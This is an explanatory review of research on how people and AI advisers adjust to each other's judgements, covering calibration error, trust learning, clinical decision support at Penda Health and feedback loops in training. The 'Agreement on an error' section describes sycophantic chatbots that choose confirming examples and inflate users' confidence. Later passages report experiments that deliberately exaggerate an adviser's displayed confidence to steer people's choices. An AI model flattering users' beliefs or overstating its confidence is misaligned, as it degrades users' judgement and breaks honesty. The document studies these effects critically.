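# How people and AI systems calibrate each other's decisions through repeated interaction

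## What does it mean for people and AI systems to calibrate each other?

A person and an AI system calibrate each other when both change over time in ways that make the resulting judgements more accurate. Doctors, loan officers and programmers now make many of their decisions with advice from an AI system, often the same one every day. They may learn which advice to follow and which to ignore. The system may change because its developers revise it or because it learns from what the person does. Researchers in human–computer interaction, machine learning and statistics study whether such changes improve accuracy.

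In early 2025, for example, Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, added a tool named AI Consult to the electronic record that its clinicians fill in during a visit. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and treat people of every age for every kind of complaint. The tool sends the notes written so far to a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern, or red for a possible danger that the clinician must read about before continuing. The clinician still makes the decision. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) followed 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. About half the clinicians saw the colours. For the rest, the tool ran without showing them, so the researchers could see which alerts would have appeared.

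Both the clinicians and the tool changed. At the start of the study, 45% of visits in the group with the tool drew a red alert at a first check. By the end, 35% did, while the share in the comparison group stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians had begun to avoid what set off the alerts without needing an alert in that visit to prompt them. Penda's staff also changed the tool. In early tests, it had raised red alerts over gaps in the patient's history that clinicians could not have filled without drastically changing how they took notes, so staff loosened the threshold. After the launch, staff used clinicians' feedback to edit the tool further so that it would stop calling for tests that the clinics could not do.

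### Calibration and calibration error

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of statements that prove correct. If a diagnostic model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 diagnoses, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Calibration error averages such gaps over every level of confidence. Sort the cases into groups of similar confidence, take the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and weight each difference by the size of its group:

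calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in group b and N is the total number of cases. The absolute value keeps errors in opposite directions from canceling out. Suppose the same model gives 60% confidence on another 100 cases and is right on 80 of them. Across all 200 cases, its average confidence is 70%, and it is right on 140, which is also 70%. But its confidence is 20 points too high in the first group and 20 points too low in the second, so its calibration error is 0.20.

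In a real and rather extreme example from the summer of 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve, and then try to solve them (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). After an audit, 87 problems remained.

| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated probability | Share solved |
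|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The weighted gaps come to a calibration error of 0.513. Going by its own probabilities the model should have solved about 54 problems, and it solved nine. The probabilities were still good for something: of the 17 problems rated at 75% or more it solved four, against five of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the numbers to decide what to try first, though not to guess how many would fall. (The model chose the problems itself, so the test is silent on how it behaves below 50%.)

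The gaps are smaller on more ordinary questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the "clean" condition and mildly overconfident in the "buried" one.

Calibration is different from accuracy. If one patient in ten has a disease, a model that gives every patient a 10% chance of having it is perfectly calibrated but no use in finding the sick. A model can also be right most of the time and still give far too high a probability to its wrong answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and one human volunteer on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower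 is better. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7% right and the volunteer 70.5%, but their Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.103 and 0.105, because the volunteer was less confident when wrong.

Calibration is also a property of a group of cases, not of a single case. Suppose 50 of 100 patients are ill. One model gives every patient a 50% chance of being ill. Another gives 90% to 50 patients, of whom 45 are ill, and 10% to the other 50, of whom five are ill. Both models are calibrated, but they give the same patient very different probabilities. Jessica Hullman, who studies how people use predictions, concludes in a blog post on calibration and decision-making that you can know predictions are calibrated without knowing whether the decision in front of you is a good one.

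### From a calibrated system to calibrated reliance

Reliance is how closely a person's decision follows the system's advice, and an override is a decision to reject it. Reliance is well calibrated when the person follows advice that is likely to be right and overrides advice that is likely to be wrong.

Hullman points out that a person can simply believe a calibrated system's prediction only when they know nothing else about the case. A doctor usually knows more, and the patient's manner or a detail missing from the record may be a good reason to depart from a prediction that is perfectly calibrated on the data the model had. If doctors never had such reasons, the clinic could automate the decision.

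People can easily rely poorly on a system that gives good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult, run after the study at Penda, in which the instructions to the model were fixed. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs that had come with red alerts and judged about 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the 1,000, partly followed 57.3% and disregarded the rest. The panel found their decision to follow the advice or not justified in only 28.4% of cases. Since most of the advice was good, clinicians probably relied on it too little. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses, but treatment failed about as often in both arms (2.2% of patients with the tool, 2.0% without;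 the adjusted difference was not significant).

### Who changes in response to whom

Over a series of joint decisions, only the person may change, only the system may change, both may change, or neither may. Neither changes when a person consults a fixed tool, gets no feedback, and treats its hundredth answer exactly as they treated its first. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the tool's instructions stayed the same throughout, so only the clinicians could adjust to the other party. Only the system changes when a writing assistant infers a user's taste from their corrections while the user goes on writing as before. Adjustment is one-way when one party changes in response to the other but the other does not respond in kind.

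In mutual adaptation, each side changes in response to the other. Penda's clinicians and the early AI Consult are one example, though the staff made the changes to the tool. Te'eni and colleagues' "reciprocal human–machine learning" is a more deliberate example. *Socioduality* (2026) describes it as a process in which experts and machine-learning models sort material into categories over several cycles, and feedback from each affects how the other classifies in the next cycle. To tell the four patterns apart in data, researchers need comparison groups in which one side cannot change.

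Mutual adaptation can mean that both parties improve, but it can also mean that each adjusts to an earlier version of the other. Radiologists, for example, often work with software that gives a scan a severity score. *Is a score enough?* (Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a radiologist's sense of what a 3 means shifts with experience, while a scan that scored 3 before a software update may score 2 after it. The radiologist's sense of the scores will then lag behind the scores. This argument is based on how such systems work, not on measurements of the lag, but it isn't specific to radiology.

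### Agreement on an error

Mutual calibration requires each party's response to the other to bring judgements closer to the ground truth, meaning the correct answer as established independently of both. Mutual adaptation is not enough, because two parties can adjust to each other until they agree while one of them becomes less accurate. For example, a clinician might estimate that 50% of a group of patients have some disease, and a model might estimate 70%, when the true share is 30%. If both settle on 60% after several rounds of adjustment, the model's error shrinks from 40 points to 30, but the clinician's grows from 20 to 30. A measure of agreement alone would count this as a success.

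Something similar can happen inside a single conversation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a perfectly rational user who is trying to find out how some part of the world works. The user tells a chatbot their current hypothesis, receives an example, and updates by Bayes' rule, which shifts belief toward the hypotheses that better predicted the example. If the chatbot draws its examples from the real process, the user's beliefs move toward the truth. If it picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, the user becomes more confident in that hypothesis whether or not it is true. Across a population of such users, each person's confidence grows, but the share who hold any given hypothesis stays, on average, where the initial evidence put it.

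An experiment tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds they gave a guess and a confidence rating, and between rounds a chatbot gave them a new example. Only 5.9% found the rule with an unmodified GPT-5.1, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even-number sequences chosen without regard to their guesses, though this comparison was exploratory. The unmodified chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as a version instructed to confirm their guesses. As the chatbot fitted its examples to the person, the person became more confident, and most pairs ended up less well calibrated than they began.

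Even a careful user can spiral into false beliefs with a sycophantic chatbot. In the formal model of *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), warning users about sycophancy reduces the spiraling but doesn't eliminate it, and neither does removing the chatbot's factual errors. When a person and an AI system both adapt to each other, they may also never reach agreement. *NestRL* (2026), a paper on training AI teammates, notes that the two can oscillate or drift without settling.

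By this standard, the Penda study gives better evidence of calibration for the clinicians than for the tool. A drop in red alerts shows only that clinicians' notes came to suit the tool. The evidence on accuracy comes from 108 physicians who rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. These ratings are an imperfect measure, since two physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than chance would produce. The clinicians also had coaching, and Penda showed them how they ranked against colleagues, so the improvement can't all be credited to the tool. Still, the clinicians' decisions do seem to have become more accurate. The evidence that the tool became more accurate is weaker. Staff loosened its thresholds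 to keep clinicians from ignoring it, which is a sensible reason, but a change made for that reason could leave a red alert either more or less likely to be right.

### Three timescales

The speed at which a system changes determines what a study can observe of this mutual calibration. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of the field by Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), distinguishes three timescales. Within a single episode, such as one conversation, a system can respond to what the person has just said, as the chatbot in the number puzzle did, but its underlying model doesn't change and a new conversation starts afresh. Across sessions, it can change through stored memory, such as a record of the preferences that a user's past edits reveal. Over the system's whole life, developers retrain it, replace the model or, as at Penda, rewrite its instructions.

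Retraining is the slowest of these and reaches the most people, because one user's decisions can alter the advice that strangers get. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which AI systems amplified biases in judgement and people who interacted with them then adopted the amplified bias, so that small errors grew. If developers then train the next system on those people's judgements, the amplified bias feeds back into the AI.

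People don't adjust on such a schedule. A user who becomes overconfident in one conversation carries that overconfidence into the next, even if the system retains nothing from the first.

### How often researchers study both directions

Moghaddam and Alipour also recorded whether the person or the AI adapted to the other in each of the 50 works they reviewed. Neither adapted in 23 works, only the AI did in 8, only the person did in 12, and both did in 7 (14%).

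These figures describe the 50 works, not the field as a whole. The authors browsed the conferences and journals where such research appears and ran searches, revising the terms as they read. From 124 candidates, they kept 69 after reading titles and abstracts and 44 after reading the full texts, then added six by following citations from the works they judged central. They stopped when a further pass turned up no new kind of mechanism. This method suits their aim of cataloguing mechanisms but is a poor way to estimate how common each one is. The 50 also include benchmarks and a model for interpreting sensor data, for which the question of who adapts hardly arises, and the seven two-way works include a theoretical account of whole societies.

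A different search gives a very different share. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) looked for papers that used terms such as "co-learning" and "mutual adaptation", and set out to exclude those in which only the machine adapted. About 84% of the papers they kept involved two-way adaptation, roughly as expected given how they were selected.

Neither count measures how often people and AI systems made each other more accurate, because both record the direction of change but not whether it led toward the truth. Only 11 of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed observed anyone beyond a single episode, so the other 39 would have missed any effect of stored memory or retraining.

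## Do people learn how far to trust an AI system's confidence?

Mutual calibration is easiest to study from the person's side, using an AI system that never changes. People can learn to correct for such a system's confidence even when it is badly miscalibrated, at least if they are told immediately after each answer whether it was right. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) showed this with 200 online participants in a task that took about nine minutes. On each of 50 trials, dots of two colours moved on a screen for one second. An AI then named the colour with more dots and gave its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was correct, saw the result immediately, and earned a cent for each correct judgement.

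In fact, each colour had the same number of dots, so participants had no useful evidence of their own. A program simulated the AI, counting half of its answers as right and drawing its confidence scores from fixed distributions. The AI was a frozen system, meaning one that cannot change during a study, so any improvement had to come from participants learning what its scores meant.

Each participant used one of four versions of the AI. The standard version gave high confidence scores when it was right and low scores when it was wrong. The overconfident version shifted all the scores up, and the underconfident version shifted them down. In the reverse version, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

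| Version | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reverse | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants initially assumed that the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence score was high. In the overconfident version, they accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers early on and only 19% by the end. In the reverse version, the same assumption made their judgments less accurate than chance at first, and many never overcame it. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in this version correctly judged 60% of the answers or fewer, compared with fewer than 15% of participants in each of the other versions. The reverse version's late average of 69% therefore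 combines people who had learned that the scores were reversed with people who were close to guessing.

The task was easier than it looks, because the confidence scores for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped. Going by the distributions, the standard AI was right more than 99% of the time when it showed 70% confidence, so it wasn't calibrated in the usual sense either. Participants mostly had to find a cut-off score and learn whether the answers above or below it tended to be right. With a calibrated system, a person would need to see far more answers to learn that those scored 80% are right more often than those scored 70%.

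### A model of the learning

Li and Steyvers explain the results with a model in which each person carries two numbers. One is baseline trust, b, which raises or lowers the person's estimate whatever score the AI gives. The other is sensitivity to confidence, w, which sets how much a change in the score changes the estimate. The model works in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. If the AI's confidence is c, then the person's estimate v of the chance that it is right satisfies

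log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the score at face value. Someone with a negative b discounts every score, and someone with a negative w reads higher scores as lower confidence.

After each trial, the person compares the estimate with the result. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is g − v, and both numbers shift in proportion to it:

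new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The two α's are learning rates, which can differ between right and wrong answers. The model is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on Pavlovian conditioning.

For example, a newcomer with average starting values for baseline trust (b = 0.60) and sensitivity (w = 0.69) might see the overconfident AI give an answer with 70% confidence. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85, so the log-odds of the person's estimate that the answer is right are 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.85 = 1.19, or 77%. The answer turns out to be wrong, so the prediction error is −0.77. The fitted learning rates after a wrong answer from this AI were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. Baseline trust therefore falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.25, and sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.77 × 0.85 = 0.66. The next time the AI shows 70%, the person will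 put its chance of being right at 69%.

A right answer mostly changes sensitivity. If the AI now shows 90% confidence and is right, the learning rates for right answers (0.29 and 0.55) leave baseline trust at 0.29 but raise sensitivity to 0.85. Over 50 trials, updates like these lowered average baseline trust in this version from 0.62 to −1.9 and raised sensitivity to almost 3. By then, participants treated a score of 60% as roughly a one-in-three chance that the AI was right, and a score of 80% as a chance of nearly nine in ten.

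The same rule describes how people mastered the reverse version. When the AI shows 20% and is right, the prediction error is positive but the log-odds of 20% are negative, so w goes down, and enough such trials take it below zero. Those who learned ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15. Those who didn't ended at 0.01, which means they had given up on the scores altogether. In the model, they changed w too slowly. Their learning rate after a wrong answer was 0.015, compared with 0.50 for the learners. This describes the failure more than it explains it. The model's predictions matched people's choices on 75% of trials, but other rules could probably do about as well.

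### Beliefs that stay where they are

In another study, people learned more slowly even though they saw every correct answer. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with one simulated assistant on three tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, in varying order. On every trial they chose between the assistant's answer and their own, saw the correct answer, and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

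The researchers compared these statements with what Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose someone thinks the assistant has a 70% chance of being right, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen it get seven out of ten answers right. After one wrong answer the count is seven out of eleven, so the belief should drop to 64%. On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule prescribes, which in this example would leave them at 67%.

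They also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated the assistant at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as rational. This seems too strict, since a system that is good at one thing is often good at another, and participants couldn't have known that this one wasn't. Still, people who moved from the picture task to the grammar task started with too much trust in an assistant that was wrong 70% of the time, and then lost that trust at half speed. This matters because people's beliefs about the assistant's accuracy were the strongest predictor of whether they used its answers, ahead of their confidence in themselves.

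The half-speed average combines two very different kinds of response. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) returned to the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the belief reports did not change after feedback. Those that did change moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. The 95% figure overstates how well people update, because it excludes every case in which they should have changed their report but did not. A report was more likely to change when the result was more surprising, and slightly more likely in the first three trials of a task than later.

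Someone whose belief slips from 70% to 68% may not bother to move the slider, so an unmoved slider doesn't prove that the person learned nothing. But some participants never moved it in all 30 trials, even though they saw results just as surprising as everyone else's. Their stated belief was, on average, 29.5 points away from the assistant's actual accuracy both at the start of a task and at the end. Among the others, the gap shrank from 30.5 points to 21.1.

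People can also learn something quickly and then hold on to it for too long. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated question-answering system was right, over 60 questions, and saw the result after each. For one group, the system got questions 11 to 15 wrong with high confidence, then went back to normal. Afterwards, this group bet an average of 5 cents and judged the system correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% for people who never saw those errors. Five right answers with low confidence had a smaller effect. When the researchers mixed trivia with maths questions, confident errors in one subject lowered bets on both, though less on the other subject.

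Participants had no way of knowing that the fault had gone, so their wariness after five confident mistakes was reasonable, but they were slow to find out. In a further test, people who had seen five such errors bet no more after question 40 than before it, although they had become better at telling when the system was right. In Li and Steyvers's terms, it looks as though sensitivity recovered while baseline trust stayed low. If an AI system really did improve, say after an update, someone with this lingering distrust would keep overriding its good advice.

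### Correcting the scores instead

If people are slow to adjust to bad scores, developers could calibrate the scores instead, but in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), calibration alone did not bring people's decisions closer to a model's forecasts or change how much they said they trusted the model. The study used forecasts of rain and of loan repayment. Each participant saw 20 forecasts. For each one, they rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan, and then saw what had happened. Some people got a neural network's raw scores, which had a calibration error of 0.089 for rain and 0.064 for loans. Others got corrected scores with an error below 0.01.

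Twenty outcomes are probably too few for anyone to notice errors of this size. If it rains on seven of ten days with an 80% forecast, that is only one day fewer than expected. The errors were much larger in Li and Steyvers's overconfident version, where answers with 60% confidence were almost always wrong.

Decisions did follow the forecasts more closely when Nizri and colleagues exaggerated the calibrated scores. They reasoned that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, so a forecaster who wants to be understood as meaning 80% has to say more than 80%. Their formula turns 80% into about 94% and 20% into about 13%. The numbers that people followed best were therefore ones that would fail a test of calibration. (The researchers measured whether decisions tracked the forecasts, not whether the decisions turned out well.)

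Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found a much larger benefit from calibrated confidence in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, saw an AI's answer labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence was calibrated and by 2 points when it was miscalibrated.

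However, "calibrated" here describes single answers, either a right answer with high confidence or a wrong answer with low confidence. Every participant saw eight calibrated answers and seven miscalibrated ones, all from the same AI and in the same order, so the confidence label was almost no guide overall to whether the AI was right. Someone who always followed confident answers and ignored unsure ones would do well on the eight and badly on the seven without having learned anything about the AI. The experiment is good evidence that people take confidence at face value and that this can hurt them. Fregosi and colleagues also suggest that people may sense when confidence is out of line, because they rated the calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But the ratings are weak evidence for this, because right answers with high confidence are useful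 whether or not anyone senses calibration.

### Learning without the answers

Outside the laboratory, users often learn whether the advice was right only weeks later, or never. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied a similar situation in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (the DGP, or data-generating process, is here the hidden workings of the AI). They showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could then revise their estimate. They were never told the person's real age.

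In Kovach and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right about 76% of the time. Participants' estimates were on the right side of 50% for 61.8% of the faces before the AI's advice and 66.2% after it, and 91% of participants would have done better by copying the AI. Participants showed no clear trend in accuracy or in how they revised their estimates over 160 rounds, three times as many as in Li and Steyvers's experiment. Telling people the AI's accuracy didn't help either. Half of the participants read at the start that it was about 76%, but at the end they estimated it at 68% on average, compared with 67% among those who had received no information.

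Surprisingly, people also revised their estimates more when they had been nearly certain than when they had been unsure. When they had been almost certain that someone was under 21, giving an average estimate of 2.5% that the person was over 21, a verdict of "over 21" raised their estimate to 31.8%. When their estimate had been just below 50%, the same verdict moved it by only about 8 points. If their first estimates were calibrated and the AI's mistakes were unrelated to theirs, Bayes' rule would take them from 2.5% to about 7%, and from 45% to about 69%. The large revisions make more sense if people were overconfident at first, which is likely given how often they were wrong. The small revisions are harder to justify, because the AI could help most in the cases where people knew least.

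People can also learn to repeat an AI system's mistakes when they aren't told the correct answers. In the best-known demonstration, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants sorted images of fictional tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. Everyone practised the rule first, and people working without the AI seldom broke it. The simulated AI classified 50 of 60 samples correctly but misclassified every sample of one type, those with a 40/60 split.

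In the second of their three experiments, with 199 people, those who had the AI's advice misjudged 35% of the samples of this type, compared with 6% for those without it. Their errors became more frequent as the session went on. After the researchers removed the AI, the same people still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% in the other group. Their judgments of samples with an exactly even split also leaned in the direction of the AI's advice, although the AI had never classified samples of that type. In the third experiment, errors fell only from 37% to 33% after the AI was removed. Practicing alone first did not prevent the errors, since people who misjudged 7% of these samples on their own misjudged 37% once the AI began advising them. Most participants noticed that the AI made mistakes (58% in the second experiment and 81% in the third), but many of them still copied its mistakes.

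Li and Steyvers's participants were told the correct answers but had no evidence of their own, and most recognized when the AI's confidence was misleading. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, participants could see the evidence but weren't told the answers, and many came to agree with an AI that was visibly wrong. The comparison suggests that feedback protects people more than being able to check for themselves, but it doesn't establish this because the experiments differ in other ways. For example, the AI in Vicente and Matute's tissue experiment showed no confidence scores.

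### Confidence in oneself

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, varied the feedback within a single experiment, but measured people's confidence in themselves. Their 270 participants read short profiles and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They did one block of 40 profiles alone, one with an AI and another alone. Half of them learned after each profile whether they had been right. The AI's average confidence, 80.4%, closely matched its accuracy, 80%. Without its help, participants were right about 64% of the time, and this did not change from block to block.

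In the middle block, participants gave their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's, but their average confidence still drifted towards the AI's. Some who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, and some who started out less confident became more so. Without feedback, the drift persisted after the AI was removed. With feedback, the drift was weaker, and by the last block people's confidence no longer differed significantly from where it had started. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised the person, shared the decision, or made it alone while the person watched.

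For most people, this made calibration worse. Suppose someone is right 64% of the time but 72% confident, so they are overconfident by 8 points. If working with an AI that is 80% confident raises their confidence to 76%, they become overconfident by 12 points, even though the AI's confidence in its own answers was accurate. In the middle block, 201 of the 270 participants were also overconfident but less confident than the AI. Only 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence would improve their calibration.

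The drift also made participants' confidence a less useful guide to their accuracy. Before they worked with the AI, the more accurate participants were slightly more confident than the others (a correlation of 0.17), but afterwards Li and colleagues found no such relation. People need some sense of their own accuracy to decide when to override an AI. Among participants who had the AI as an adviser, those whose confidence was worse calibrated more often kept a wrong answer when the AI had the right one. No group did all three blocks without an AI, so practice or boredom may account for part of the change. If the AI did cause the drift, a system that adjusted its confidence to the user's would be responding to confidence it had helped to shape.

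### Saying "I don't know"

People who are unsure can also decline to answer, but advice from an AI makes them much less likely to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers deliberately chose six questions that their AI almost always got wrong, all about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

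In one of the later experiments, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. People without the AI averaged 30 and got 28% of the questions right, so on average their confidence was close to their accuracy. With the AI, they averaged 76 and got 10% right. Some of them must have abandoned their own correct answers for the AI's.

The AI in this study was nearly always wrong, which is unusual for an adviser. If an AI were usually right, it would be sensible for people to answer more questions and to be more confident in their answers. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers would fall as much with such an AI. Six questions also gave people little chance to discover how bad the advice was.

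Money helped a little. When people earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those with the AI consulted it slightly less often (on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4) and got 17% right instead of 10%. But they still declined only 2% of the questions. They lost about 6 cents per question, while people without the AI lost about 1 cent. Both groups would have lost nothing by leaving every question blank. In the next experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded participants of the stakes before each question. Those with the AI declined 8% of the questions, and those without it declined 41%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries now do at the top of many search results. With money at stake, people who saw the answer declined 7% of the questions, and people who didn't see it declined 39%.

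## What does an AI system learn from the people who use it?

The AI advisers in these experiments gave the same advice whatever people did with it. When a system is in everyday use, its developers can record how people respond and train the next version on those responses. Whether the next version is more accurate depends on which responses they use, because many responses show what a person accepted, which may not have been true.

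### What each response measures

An AI system might read chest scans, estimate the chance of pneumonia and draft a report for a doctor to sign. The most obvious thing for it to learn from is the doctor's final diagnosis. This brings the system closer to the truth when the doctor had information it lacked, such as a blood test result. But when the doctor just accepted the system's answer, the system is trained on its own output. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people copied an AI's mistakes on tissue samples, so training on their answers would have reinforced those mistakes. Developers can ask for a diagnosis before the doctor sees the advice, but this only partly solves the problem, because the same people went on making some of the same mistakes after the AI was gone.

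Overrides show where the doctor and the system disagree. Suppose developers train the system to give the opposite answer whenever a doctor overrides it on a yes-or-no question. Each justified override then corrects an error and each unjustified one introduces an error, so the system becomes more accurate only if more than half of the overrides are justified. The randomised trial of AI Consult gives reason to doubt that they are. Clinicians disregarded roughly 230 outputs, at least 150 of which were mostly good advice, and a system that learned to withhold those outputs would have become worse. The absence of an override is even harder to interpret, because the record is the same whether the doctor agreed with the system or never looked at its answer.

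An edit gives an AI system more information than a rejection, because it shows what the person wanted instead. If a doctor changes "left lung" to "right lung" in a draft report, the edit corrects an error. If they change "commence treatment" to "start treatment", it reflects a preference. A system that learns from both will pick up the doctor's style along with the facts. Programmers can separate the two by testing whether the edited code works better than the original.

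Ratings measure whether a person liked an answer, and people usually give them before they can know whether it was right. A thumbs-down on an answer that gives the wrong dose helps if the person has spotted the error, but a thumbs-up on a confident wrong answer does harm.

Developers can use a person's stated confidence to sort cases, but they also need to know the outcomes to correct the system. For example, if the patients a doctor calls "probably fine" turn out to be ill more often than the system estimated, developers can raise its estimates for that group.

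### Correcting confidence or fitting a habit

Suppose the system gives 80% confidence to each of 100 diagnoses. The doctor accepts 90 of them, but only 60 are correct. If developers train the confidence score to predict whether a diagnosis is correct, it will fall to 60%. If they train it to predict whether the doctor will accept the diagnosis, it will rise to 90%. The 90% score matches how often the doctor accepts the diagnoses but overstates how often they are correct by 30 percentage points. A developer who has only the record of acceptances cannot detect this error.

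Developers can also study people's habits to help them make more accurate decisions. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) did this by exaggerating an adviser's confidence. Participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and how much someone earned. They answered on a sliding scale, saw advice, and could then move the slider. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which stood in for an AI and was right about 80% of the time. People changed their answers only about half the time.

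Two small neural networks learned from these responses, one to predict whether a person would move the slider and the other to predict how far. The researchers then looked for the distortion of the advice that would bring the predicted final answers closest to the correct ones. If A is the log-odds of the answer that the advice favours, people see

shown confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β))

With α = 1 and β = 0, people see the adviser's original confidence. Raising β to 1 changes a displayed confidence of 60% to 80%, and the answer it recommends is always shown with at least 73% confidence. The best fit had a large β, so it overstated the adviser's confidence most when that confidence was low.

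The researchers tested the formula on new participants, 50 for each task, who saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Seeing the exaggerated confidence made people more accurate on nearly all the tasks. When the team repeated two of the tasks with British participants, the exaggerated confidence raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

The advice was more accurate than the participants. In the first round of data collection, they were right 64% to 73% of the time on their own, so almost anything that made them follow the advice more would have improved their scores. They also never learned the correct answers, so they had no way to discover the exaggeration. Li and Steyvers's participants, who did get feedback, learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people would not change, which they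 acknowledged was a limitation. They also said that their method can mislead users and was not suitable for practical use.

### Using the person's own confidence

A year later, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez offered an explanation, in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, for why people may not make the best decisions even when a system's confidence scores are calibrated. A sensible person who weighs their own confidence against the system's should be no less willing to act when both are higher. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that in some situations every strategy that follows this rule falls short of the best possible one, even if the system is perfectly calibrated.

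In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) later set up such a situation as an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, stated how likely it was that a card drawn at random from the pile would be red, and guessed its colour. The player then saw the AI's estimate, could revise the guess, and saw the drawn card. Players gained a point for a correct final guess and lost one for a wrong guess, and each point was worth £0.12 at the end.

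A calibrated AI could be unhelpful here. For example, it could give a 54% chance of red for two piles, one with 45 red cards (69% of the pile) and the other with 25 (38%). It would be calibrated because the two percentages average out to 54%. But one version of the game biased the cards that players saw, so a player would typically see about 9 red cards out of 21 from the mostly red pile and about 14 out of 21 from the mostly black pile. A player who sees the AI's 54% should therefore bet on red when few red cards are showing, which no sensible player would do.

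The researchers measure the worst reversal of this kind as the maximum alignment error:

alignment error = max [P(red | a, h) − P(red | a′, h′)], where a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

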